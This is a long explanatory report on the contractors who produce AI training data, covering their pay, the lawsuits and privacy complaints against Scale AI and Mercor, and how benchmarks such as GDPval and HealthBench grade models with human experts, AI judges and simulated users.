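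In 2025, thousands of Mercor contractors worked on a project called Musen. They earned $21 an hour tagging the people and products in short videos from Facebook and Instagram. Mercor didn't officially name the client, but the workers understood that it was Meta. Five contractors told Forbes that the project's Slack group had more than 5,000 members at one point. In October, managers told workers to expect work until at least December.

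In early November, they found themselves locked out of Slack. An email told them that the project had ended because of changes in its scope. Within hours, Mercor invited many of them to join a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour. (Ngo (2025), in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, gives the date as 11 November, citing Business Insider. Forbes's account fits 5 November better.)

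Lindsay, the illustrator, was among those who moved to Nova, and she told Dzieza it was exactly the same job. For someone working 20 hours a week, the move cut weekly pay by 24%, from $420 to $320. Mercor had also removed most of the chat channels, including the one for support, and workers could no longer message each other privately. There were no team leaders to answer questions. When somebody wrote to the support address, the email went to more than a thousand people on the project, who began replying to everyone.

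It isn't clear whether Mercor or Meta kept the $5 cut from workers' hourly pay. Mercor passes on about two-thirds of what customers pay to workers, so Meta might have been paying $31.50 for each hour on Musen before the cut. If that price stayed the same, Mercor's share rose from about a third to almost half. If Meta also cut its price by a quarter, Mercor's share hardly changed. Neither company has published the price.

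Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that project work "can extend, pause, or end at any time", and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. That is a fair description of the contract, but managers had given Musen's workers a date in December, and it is reasonable to plan rent around a date from a manager. A former employee claimed that Mercor had once lacked policies on personnel and legal matters. When Gazetteer SF asked about this, Hagberg replied that the company had built up its policies as it grew.

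The closure and the lower offer are well documented, since Forbes saw Mercor's email and Dzieza heard much the same story from other contractors. Only the workers' accounts support the claim that the two jobs were identical. Nobody has reported how many people accepted the new rate, a figure that would show how badly they needed the work. Some stayed even though $16 was below the minimum wage for employees in their state.

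### Why people take the work

Pay is the obvious reason people take this work, and it can be good compared with the alternatives. A woman with an Ivy League doctorate, whom Futurism calls Jen, had moved in with her sister and was living on food stamps when she applied for a Mercor job at $55 an hour, far more than she earned as a cashier and substitute teacher. Dzieza met a playwright who made $10,000 a month from training work.

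It is more useful to compare Kenyan pay with what workers could earn in other jobs open to them than with the national average of $540 a month, which makes it look low. Where formal jobs are scarce, $250 a month may well be the best offer. That explains why people accept it and why employers don't have to offer more.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that workers value flexible and accessible work. A parent or someone with a disability may be able to work from home at odd hours when they couldn't commute to an office. But this flexibility depends on having enough tasks. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, could in theory choose her hours at Mercor, but when tasks arrived at seven in the evening, just as her son came home, she had to take them before others did.

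Some people enjoy the work itself. Katya liked experimenting with the models on her first project and said it was "like having a real job". The members of the African Content Moderators Union object to their conditions but regard moderation itself as skilled work that deserves recognition. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) describes social workers, journalists, psychologists and others who helped the organisation Tattle build datasets for online safety. Most were satisfied with their pay but cared more about the project's goals than about pay. Unlike most commercial trainers, they knew what the data was for.

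### Are trainers replacing themselves?

In the American survey, 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other workers' jobs, and 36% believed the same about their own. Katie Williams, a video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor, joked to friends that she was training AI to take her job someday, according to Futurism.

Several of the people Dzieza interviewed believe they have already lost work to AI. Chris used to draft episodes of a television show, until the producers started using ChatGPT instead. Lindsay lost 85% of her design work within a year and blames image generators. Ernest taught online for a company that replaced him with a chatbot. All three then took jobs producing data for AI.

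These cases show that people who have lost work turn to training AI, but not how much of the lost work AI caused. Hiring was generally weak. On Handshake, which is both a job site for students and a data vendor, job postings fell by more than 16% in the year to August 2025, while applications per posting rose by 26%. Journalism jobs were scarce long before chatbots could write. Carla McCanna had just finished a master's degree in journalism when a recruiter for Outlier contacted her through her university's Handshake portal, Nieman Lab reports.

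Refusing the work would do little to protect anyone's profession. If one of Musen's 5,000 workers had quit on principle, that person would have lost $21 an hour and the model would have learned just as much. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) reports that some workers are betting that training AI is the best way to stay employable. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Dzieza that workers may need something like a union to sell their data collectively, so that companies can't play them off against each other. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Kenyan workers have formed a Data Labelers Association to press for better conditions. But organising may give these workers less leverage than it gives taxi drivers, because AI developers can move remote work to another country far more easily than taxi companies can move theirs.

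Trainers' own jobs may be the first that their work makes obsolete. A man with a master's degree in linguistics told Dzieza that he had written three or four rubrics a week for a year, each for a question that the client's model got wrong. By late 2025 the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he tried, and he struggled to finish even one rubric a week. His colleagues had the same trouble, and the project closed. Five months later he was still out of work, and the vendors were advertising for doctors, teachers and human-resources managers.

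## What does the law require of the companies?

In the United States, employees who lose their jobs because a project closes can usually claim unemployment benefit, but independent contractors cannot. Employees also have a right to a minimum wage and overtime pay, and California adds meal breaks, rest breaks and repayment of work expenses. Vendors hire most trainers as contractors and so avoid these obligations. Mercor could therefore offer Musen's workers $16 an hour in states where it would have had to pay an employee more.

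Courts decide whether a worker is an employee or a contractor by looking at how the worker and the company work together in practice, not only at what the contract says. If a court decides that the worker was an employee, the company may owe years of back pay, plus penalties and interest.

### California's three-part test

California presumes that a worker is an employee, and a company that disagrees has to prove otherwise. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a guide by a law firm that represents workers, lists three conditions. The company must meet all of them:

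- **A:** The worker is free from the company's control, both under the contract and in fact.
- **B:** The work is outside the company's usual business.
- **C:** The worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

Suppose a trainer in Oakland writes rubrics for scheduling tasks. She works when she likes and can turn down any project. The vendor sets her pay and a time limit for each rubric, takes screenshots while she works, and has reviewers grade the rubrics.

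Condition A could go either way. Her freedom to choose her hours and refuse work is evidence for the vendor. Grading doesn't count heavily against the vendor, since people who hire a plumber also check the repair. But few of them monitor the plumber minute by minute or dictate how long each joint should take. The time limits and screenshots control how she works as well as what she delivers, and a judge could easily find that this is too much control.

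The vendor has a bigger problem with B, because it sells rubrics and she writes them. It could reply that it only runs a marketplace where experts meet AI developers. Uber made a similar argument about drivers, and California's courts rejected it in 2020. (Voters then exempted app-based drivers from the test, but the exemption doesn't extend to people who train AI.)

To satisfy C, the vendor would have to show that she has her own rubric-writing business with other clients. If she is an illustrator who took up this work when commissions became scarce, she may well run a business, but it isn't a rubric-writing business.

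She is an employee if the vendor fails any one of the three, so flexible hours alone can't make her a contractor. The result is less certain for some of the best-paid trainers. California exempts certain professions from the test, including licensed lawyers who are practising law, and applies an older, more flexible test to them. It is debatable whether a lawyer who writes grading criteria for a chatbot is practising law.

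The answer may be different outside California, because federal wage law has a looser test based on how much the worker depends economically on the company. The US Department of Labor released a new rule on contractor status on 19 November 2026, according to Littler's *DOL Releases Final Rule Regarding Independent Contractor Status* (2026). States can still give workers stronger protection than federal law does, so California keeps its test.

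### The suits against Scale and Surge

Steve McKinney, who had trained AI for Scale, filed a proposed class action in San Francisco on 10 December 2024, accusing the company of misclassifying and underpaying its workers. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024), he also alleged that workers got too little time to draft responses to questions about self-harm and violence.

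Scale's platform Outlier allegedly advertised $25 to $40 an hour, then cut or refused pay when a task ran over its time limit, as Virginia Lawyers Weekly reported in *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). Suppose a task pays $30 and has a one-hour limit. A trainer who takes two hours but is paid for one earns $15 an hour, less than California's minimum wage of $16 at the time. An employer could not legally pay an employee that little, so a large part of McKinney's wage claim depended on whether he was an employee.

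McKinney also said that software took periodic screenshots and that workers were moved to lower-paid projects without notice. He called Scale's control over its workers "Orwellian". Scale disputed the claims, and the case was moving towards trial when the two sides settled with the help of a retired judge.

Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting liability. The settlement covers contributors who worked for Scale, for a company called Smart Ecosystem or through the staffing firm HireArt while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. The court has given preliminary approval, so the lawyers can notify these workers. A judge will consider any objections before deciding whether to make the settlement final.

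The settlement is small for Scale, about five days of its 2024 revenue. Before lawyers' fees, the fund would pay $1,250 each if 10,000 people shared it, or $250 each if 50,000 did. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the workers were employees. King & Siegel read the payment as a sign that Scale would have struggled to meet conditions A and B. That is a reasonable reading of the test, but the firm looks for clients with claims like McKinney's, and companies sometimes settle cases they expect to win to avoid the cost of a trial.

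Two more suits against Scale followed McKinney's within weeks. In one, Outlier workers said the company had them write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological safeguards.

Disputes over pay can continue after a worker becomes an employee. Chloe Agape joined Scale as a contractor in November 2023, moved to a full-time hourly job by March 2024 and later received a salary. On 9 May 2025 she sued Scale and HireArt, accusing them of wage theft, and she wants to represent other workers too. Gazetteer SF reported that, on the day she sued, the federal Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale that had begun under President Biden.

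Surge was also facing a suit in California over misclassification and unpaid wages when The Verge published *Feeding the machine* in December 2025. Mercor's contractors could make the same arguments. They choose their projects, but Mercor's software monitors them closely while they work. Mercor also earns nearly all its revenue from what they produce, so condition B would be as hard for Mercor to meet as for Scale.

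### The complaints about Outlier in Europe

Privacy law can protect trainers even if no one has decided whether they are employees. On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It announced them in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). Each complaint is on behalf of one Outlier worker, and two went to the Austrian data protection authority and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch authorities.

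A company with a main office in the EU normally deals with one lead regulator. Scale has no such office, so each worker complained in the country where they live, as Rijo explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026). The regulators could therefore reach different conclusions about nearly the same facts.

noyb's first objection is to *trackers*, small pieces of code that send information about a visitor to another company. One Dutch worker recorded the network traffic on 22 May 2026 and found connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and five other services. In France, a tool called Fullstory allegedly logged cursor movements and typing, and sent data every few seconds. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) gives these details, and adds that the filings refer to as many as 19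 trackers. According to researchers, the activity records could be enough to replay a work session.

noyb's lawyer, Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" Trainers themselves are not allowed to tell anyone what they are working on. Meta, which owns Facebook, also owns 49% of Scale.

The second objection is to identity checks. Workers say they repeatedly have to submit images of their identity documents and video of their faces through a company called Persona. The third is that, according to noyb, four workers asked Scale for a copy of their personal data and Scale did not answer.

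Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It says that it discloses its practices, that contributors consent to them, and that it uses the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect customers' secrets and pay people accurately. It also says it doesn't sell contributors' data or use it to train its customers' models.

Some of this is persuasive, since a vendor has good reason to check that the person doing the work is the person it tested. But it is hard to see how telling LinkedIn which page a trainer has open would prevent fraud. Popular AI pointed out in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) that Outlier's own privacy policy says Scale shares personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing. Disclosing a practice doesn't make it lawful, because under the GDPR a company also needs a legal basis for using the data.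 Consent counts only if people give it freely, which is doubtful when they could lose paid work by refusing.

In a notice dated 19 August 2026, Scale claims a "legitimate interest", rather than consent, as its legal basis for a separate tool that records screens on some projects. This basis requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. The tool takes a screenshot about once a minute and can capture other tabs and private notifications. Scale says it normally deletes the screenshots after seven days. Contributors may refuse the tool, but then they can't do paid work on the projects that require it.

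The complaint about unanswered requests should be the easiest to decide. The GDPR gives a company one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complicated, so the regulators mainly need to check whether Scale replied. They have not yet ruled on any of the complaints. The maximum fine for such breaches is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For Scale, 4% of 2024 revenue would be about $35 million, nearly three times the California settlement.

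noyb puts the number of Outlier workers at more than 900,000, a figure that Euronews repeated in *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (2026), but five complaints can't show how many of them Scale tracked. The grievances do extend beyond privacy. On the day of the filing, Ciraolo described in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026) a report that accuses Outlier of attracting people with false promises of flexible, well-paid work. McKinney had made much the same accusation in California.

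### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers employment status and surveillance. Public debate about it mostly concerned drivers and couriers, but data workers campaigned for it too. In February 2024 a group of them presented their grievances at a forum in the European Parliament, as *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* recounts.

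Under the directive, a court must presume that a platform worker is an employee once facts indicate that the platform controls and directs the worker. The platform then has to prove otherwise. This is weaker than California's rule, which presumes employment before the worker has shown anything. Each EU country also uses its own definition of control, so the trainer in Oakland might be an employee if she moved to one country and a contractor if she moved to another.

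The limits on automated management protect contractors as well as employees. A platform may not collect data on people while they are neither working nor offering to work, process their private conversations, or use data to infer their emotional state. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks.

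According to Scale's notice on screen monitoring, automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single picture. Under the EU directive, a person would have to decide on the suspension. Workers who logged in to find no tasks, as DataAnnotation's have, could demand an explanation if the platform had restricted their accounts, but not if it had run out of work. The directive would probably still allow Outlier's face checks. It forbids searching a database of faces to identify a worker, but lets a platform compare a selfie with an earlier picture of the same person if the check is otherwise lawful.

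Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until they do, a trainer generally can't sue a private company under it. If a government is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't add a presumption that the law doesn't contain. For contracts that began before the deadline, the presumption applies only to work done after it.

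### Holding the customer responsible

Many workers at outsourcing firms are already employees, so their disputes are often about whether the firm's customer shares responsibility for their working conditions. Kenyan courts have gone furthest on this question, in cases about content moderation. Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in 2022 over working conditions and his dismissal. More than 180 other moderators sued the following year, after losing their jobs when Sama stopped doing moderation work.

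Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it had no presence in the country. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024 and allowed both cases to continue. It did not decide whether Meta had treated anyone unlawfully. Still, an AI developer that buys labels from an office in Nairobi can no longer assume that only the outsourcing firm will face lawsuits over the work.

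Moderators in Nairobi voted in May 2023 to form a union, the African Content Moderators Union. In the United States, contractors find it harder to organise because federal law protects the right to form a union only for employees. Contractors who jointly refuse to work below a certain rate may also break competition law. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want AI companies and their contractors to let data workers organise and bargain without fear of breaking their confidentiality agreements.

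Employees of contractors have the right to unionize, but it may not help much if the customer can end the contract. In April 2023, workers at the outsourcing firm Cognizant who handled content for YouTube Music voted 41 to 0 to join the Alphabet Workers Union. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the federal law on unions, found that Google was also their employer and ordered it to bargain. Google refused, and the workers lost their jobs in early 2024 when the contract ended. Google said the contract had simply expired.

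## How do people grade work that has no single right answer?

Developers need people to test assistants as well as train them. People write the tasks and judge the results, often with the same comparisons and rubrics used in training. OpenAI published two large tests in 2025. GDPval uses comparisons to grade office work, and HealthBench uses rubrics to grade conversations about health.

### GDPval

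*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyer, nurse and audio technician. OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years' experience (the average was 14) and put them through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Fewer than one applicant in ten got to contribute tasks. Each contributor wrote requests based on their own job, attached any files needed, and supplied a finished piece of work such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet.

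In one task, an audio technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page plan of the stage. The request lists what each of the five musicians plays, sings into and listens through, and places the drummer's loudspeaker at about the 10 o'clock position. At least three people reviewed every task, including one from the same occupation who confirmed that a colleague could do it with the material supplied. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI released 220.

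The professionals estimated how long each task would take, and reviewers corrected estimates that looked wrong. For the 220 public tasks the median was 5 hours. The mean was 9.5 hours, because a few tasks were very long, up to 100 hours. (Elsewhere the paper gives an average of 404 minutes, or nearly 7 hours, for the same tasks.)

OpenAI used *blind pairwise grading* to evaluate models. An expert in the occupation read the request and the files, then ranked two or more pieces of work without being told which came from a person and which from a model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Hiding the source matters because a lawyer who knows that a machine wrote a memo may judge it more harshly or more leniently. But the style of the work could still reveal its source. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to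 itself by name.

The graders often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Agreement averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected if graders chose at random and never called a tie. When OpenAI showed other experts a sample of GPT-5's losing work, 23% of their ratings put the model's version ahead of the professional's.

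OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five points less than the experts agreed with one another. It agreed with people least about the strongest OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own writing. Those are the models a developer most wants to tell apart. OpenAI also marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable by the software, some because they required internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts as graders.

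### HealthBench

In HealthBench, the model under test writes the next reply in each of 5,000 conversations about health. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the 48,562 criteria for grading these replies. Each conversation has its own criteria, with a median of 11 (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). An AI judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion.

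Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and replies are scored much as they are under the rubrics that developers use for training. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the official scoring method, which then averages the scores across conversations, so a conversation with five criteria counts as much as one with thirty.

In OpenAI's best-known example, a user has found a neighbour unresponsive. The model earns points for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and there are 16 other criteria, according to *Feeding the machine*. TechRound adds that the neighbour is still breathing, and that the reply must tell the user to phone the emergency number and open the airway. A physician has to write the criteria because the right advice depends on details like the neighbour's breathing. CPR is for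 someone who isn't breathing normally, so a good reply tells the user to watch the neighbour's breathing and start CPR if it stops. A criterion that read only "recommends CPR" would also reward a reply that said to start at once. A reply that didn't mention the ambulance until its last line could still earn most of the points, unless one of the criteria covered the order of the steps.

OpenAI also had physicians grade some replies, to see how well they agreed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, which covered 34 general criteria. Nearly every combination of reply and criterion had exactly two graders, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since they answered "met" 77% of the time, kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, is roughly 0.36. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed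 with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

Choosing the graders more carefully would hardly have helped. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual ones lowered disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Missing information made a bigger difference:

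| What was uncertain in the conversation | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.2% |
| Only the medicine itself | 13.4% |
| Something the user left out or phrased unclearly | 28.0% |

Physicians apparently disagree more about answers to a question that the patient described badly than about answers to one that medicine can't settle. This distinction explains only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement still has no known cause. Of the seven groups of criteria, physicians disagreed most on the one about seeking more context, at 30%. They are therefore no more certain than other trainers about when an assistant should ask for more information.

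### Do the scores still separate the best models?

On GDPval, experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, as good as or better than the professional's on 47.6% of tasks, compared with about 12% for GPT-4o. A few months later, GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% and its Pro version 74.1%, according to Towards AI's *TAI #183*. As models approach 100%, comparing them with the same professionals becomes less useful for determining which model is better.

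Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, avoids this limit by comparing models with each other on the same tasks. It turns the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a bigger gap means a more predictable winner. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gave these ratings in late November 2026, among others:

| Model | Rating | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | ±26 |
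| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 | ±27 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1733 | ±24 |

Under the usual Elo formula, a model that leads by *d* points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of comparisons, so Opus 5.5 should beat Gemini 4 Carbon about 68% of the time but Fable 5.2 only 55% of the time. The margins of the first four models overlap, so the test separates the leaders from the next group but doesn't show which leader is best. The ratings also don't show how any model would do against a professional. The first version of this test used a single AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro, instead of human graders, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

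HealthBench is even worse at separating the best models. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health, where scores have been close to those on the full test. The top five models were statistically tied, with scores from 0.627 (Kimi K2.6) to 0.610 (GPT-5.6 Sol). GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.176, so the test can still identify a weak model.

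Flathers and colleagues used three AI judges to score 20 models. The judges ranked the models almost identically, but the most lenient one gave marks about 0.12 higher on average than the strictest, seven times the gap between first and fifth place. A developer that changes its judge therefore can't compare its new score with an old one.

*InclusionMed* (2026), a project that ranks medical AI, dropped HealthBench because eight models scored too similarly in a trial. It kept HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI test with 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with their work. On that test, physicians' own answers scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 and ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59, according to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*. The best entry in May 2026 scored 62.7, which left some room for improvement. The scoring adjusts for length, because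 a long answer has more chances to meet a criterion than the brief one a busy doctor would write.

Another way to make a test harder is to stop giving partial credit. GDP.pdf, a test from Surge AI, has 1,275 expert-written criteria for questions about 100 long documents, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 28.2%. If each document comes with one task, a task has about 13 criteria, and a model that met each of them 92% of the time would pass only about a third of the tasks. Small improvements in reliability therefore raise the score noticeably.

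### The question the assistant never asks

GDPval's graders considered 89% of its tasks well specified and only 8% underspecified. A request that tells the technician where to put the drummer's loudspeaker leaves little to ask about. The test also excludes tasks that involve communication between people, such as arranging a coffee with Sam. A grader who compares two finished stage plans learns which is better, but not whether either model would have noticed if the request had left out the drummer.

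In one version of the test, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find a figure in the files or what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, and had particular trouble working out the context. It still had only one attempt and couldn't ask questions, so its lower score doesn't show whether it would have asked the right questions if allowed.

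HealthBench does better in this respect, because a physician can award points when the assistant asks a question, such as how long a fever has lasted. But the test ends with that reply, so the grader can't see whether the patient knew the answer or whether the assistant used it well. Liu and Liu also point out that most of the conversations are synthetic and short (a quarter have 18 words or fewer), and may lack real patients' odd phrasing and changes of subject.

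### Simulated users

To test what happens after a model asks a question, a developer needs someone to answer it. Paying a person to answer each model's questions would be slow, and the answers might vary. Many tests therefore use a simulated user, a language model that has been told what the user wants, as the studies of clarifying questions did. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) cites low cost and repeatable experiments as advantages, but concedes that perfectly imitating human users may be as hard as building human-level AI.

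An assistant that does well with simulated users may do badly with real ones, who may answer its questions less promptly and less clearly. If the assistant asks, "Which Sam do you mean?", a simulated user might immediately say Sam Ortiz, add that Thursday morning would be ideal, and thank the assistant for checking. A real user might write "the usual one", or answer three hours later with "just pick".

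In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the user in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in a fairly uniform style and rarely showed realistic frustration or vagueness. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave consistently more positive feedback.

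*Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that simulated users were more polite than people and more likely to ask questions, but tests with them overestimated agents' success only on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. A developer therefore can't correct for simulation by subtracting a fixed number of points from every score.

Simulated users can also be poor judges of the result. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a simulated user asks two agents for a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel, and the image generator fails. One agent still delivers files, but the other supplies only prompts for generating the images. The simulated user is about equally pleased with both.

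In *SWE-Together* (2026), however, four people compared pairs of programming sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and tried to pick the real one. They chose the simulated user 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Programmers' messages to an assistant may be easier to imitate than those of an annoyed airline passenger. *SimulatorArena* (2025) separately checks whether assistants get similar ratings with simulated and real users. This matters more than sounding human to a developer who wants to know which assistant is better.

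### What grading costs

A modest test might have 200 tasks, with three experts each spending an hour on each task comparing the model's work with a professional's. That takes 200 × 3 = 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work for one person. The table uses the same $60 an hour as the earlier example of rubric costs, and leaves out the vendor's share and the cost of writing the tasks.

| What the developer tests | Hours | Pay |
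|---|---|---|
| One model, one attempt at each task | 600 | $36,000 |
| One model, three attempts at each task | 1,800 | $108,000 |
| Ten models, each against the professionals' work | 6,000 | $360,000 |
| Ten models, every pair against each other | 27,000 | $1.62 million |

The last row is so large because ten models form 45 pairs. Developers can skip many of those comparisons and estimate the missing results with Elo ratings, though this widens the margins of error.

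OpenAI's own test was bigger, with three attempts from each model at each of 220 tasks and three experts grading every attempt. This required 1,980 comparisons per model, or about 14,000 for the seven models in the study. At an hour each, they would take one person seven years of full-time work. Grading is slow because the grader has to understand the task almost as well as someone doing it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a first review took 109 minutes on average, more than a quarter of the time needed to do the task from scratch.

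A developer can reuse the tasks and the professionals' work for the next model, but not the grades, because somebody has to read the new model's answers. It may also need new graders, because an expert who has seen the same stage plan in five earlier comparisons will recognise it, and the test will no longer be blind. New models also arrive quickly. Of the top 15 entries on Artificial Analysis' list, 14 date from September to November 2026. They include ten different models, some listed more than once with different settings, so the $360,000 in the table would cover about three months of releases by the leading developers.

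Even then, if a model wins about half of 200 comparisons, the margin of error is roughly 7 percentage points either way. A new version that is 3 points better could easily look worse. Adding graders makes the verdict on each task more reliable but leaves the number of tasks at 200. To halve the margin, the developer would need about 800 tasks and 2,400 hours of grading for each model.

HealthBench avoids most of this repeated work because physicians wrote the criteria once and software applies them. If a physician had to check all 48,562 criteria at one a minute, grading a single model would take 809 hours.

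In some newer tests, even more of the labour goes into preparation. *Claude Fable 5, or Mythos for the masses* reports that more than 20 maintainers of open-source software spent over 40 hours on each task in FrontierCode, a programming test. Its main set of 100 tasks therefore took at least 4,000 hours to prepare. For Agents' Last Exam, more than 300 experts turned their finished projects into tasks that need no human judges, according to a post quoted in *AI #172* by Dawn Song, who announced the test. Running Claude Fable 5 on one of these tasks costs about $15.70, and hiring three expert graders for an hour each at $60 an hour would add $180. But the experts could include only work that has an objective check, and such a check could miss that a stage plan is too cluttered for a crew to read, even if every microphone is in the right place.

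## Do benchmark scores show how assistants will do on real tasks?

A leading language model given seven people's calendars will now nearly always find half an hour when all of them are free. This is a tidy test because the request leaves nothing out, nobody replies and a program can check the answer. The model's score on such a test overstates how well it will do on real tasks, because it does worse when the request has gaps, when someone replies "could we do Leeds instead?", or when the user has standards that nobody wrote down.

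Comparing scores from different tests can give a misleading picture of the gap between benchmark and real-world performance. If a model scores 97% on one test and 16% on another, the second test may just have harder tasks. The most convincing studies keep the task the same and change one thing, such as how much detail the request includes or who judges the result.

### Calendars without people

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) gave models output from Google Calendar, Google Maps and Google Flights in their instructions, so they had full information and needed no tools. In the calendar task, according to *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), the model had to schedule a 30- or 60-minute meeting for up to seven people. A program compared its answer with the expected one. When planning trips through several cities, GPT-4 solved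 31.1% of the problems and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 34.8%. No model reached 5% on trips with ten cities.

Those scores are now out of date. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash have saturated the benchmark, meaning they score too high for it to measure further progress. Even the much smaller GPT-5-mini gets 88% on the calendar tasks, but it gets only 24% on tasks where someone has to travel between places to meet friends, and 2% on the trip-planning tasks.

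Newer benchmarks make the puzzles harder or add software for the model to operate. *SCHEDBench* (2026) sets six kinds of scheduling problem and requires the model to output only the schedule. Under its instructions, an answer with any extra characters is discarded, so a model that asked a clarifying question, such as "Which Sam do you mean?", would score nothing.

*Simplicity is Enough* (November 2026), a study of how to improve agents' instructions, includes an agent that reads a free-form brief, looks up people's calendars and creates a Zoom meeting. The agent's designers settled most of the ambiguity in advance. If the brief gives no length, the meeting lasts 30 minutes. Weekends are excluded, and an empty list of participants produces an error message. If the proposed time clashes with anything, the agent reports the clash and stops. Much of Calendar.help's most expensive work began at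 that point. The calendar is a fixed file, and the Zoom tool only checks the details and returns a message, so nobody receives an invitation.

The agents in *EmailBench* (2026) manage email, calendars, contacts and to-do lists in Microsoft Outlook. Their standing instructions are to choose the right tools, break long tasks into steps and never make up information, with no mention of asking the user questions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) has 19 office tasks, most of them fully specified, such as finding a free hour for Eve between nine and five on 3 March. It also includes a deliberately vague one, "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow."

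*MASBench* (2026) comes closest to an email thread. Each agent sees only its own schedule and has to negotiate a time with the others in ordinary language. But every participant is a language model, and the models are small or fairly old, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The researchers left Llama 3.1 8B out of the scheduling tasks because it failed so often.

A real thread with Sam could include several things that these set-ups mostly lack:

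- Sam doesn't answer for three days, and the assistant has to decide whether to chase him.
- He accepts Thursday, then remembers the dentist.
- His own assistant takes over the conversation and has never heard of "the usual place".
- The user hates meetings before ten, but the calendar shows those hours as free.
- Sam never wanted to have coffee and is being polite.

Operating the software is no longer the main obstacle. *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks* (Gjorgjievski, 2026) tested two models on 47 tasks using live accounts in 17 products, including Gmail and Google Calendar. Claude Fable 5 completed all 47 and GLM-5.2, an open model, completed 45. Composio, a company that connects agents to other software, chose the tasks and published the test on its blog. Still, an assistant that can do these tasks should be able to create an event called "Coffee", though it may invite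 the wrong person if the user knows more than one Sam.

### Taking information away

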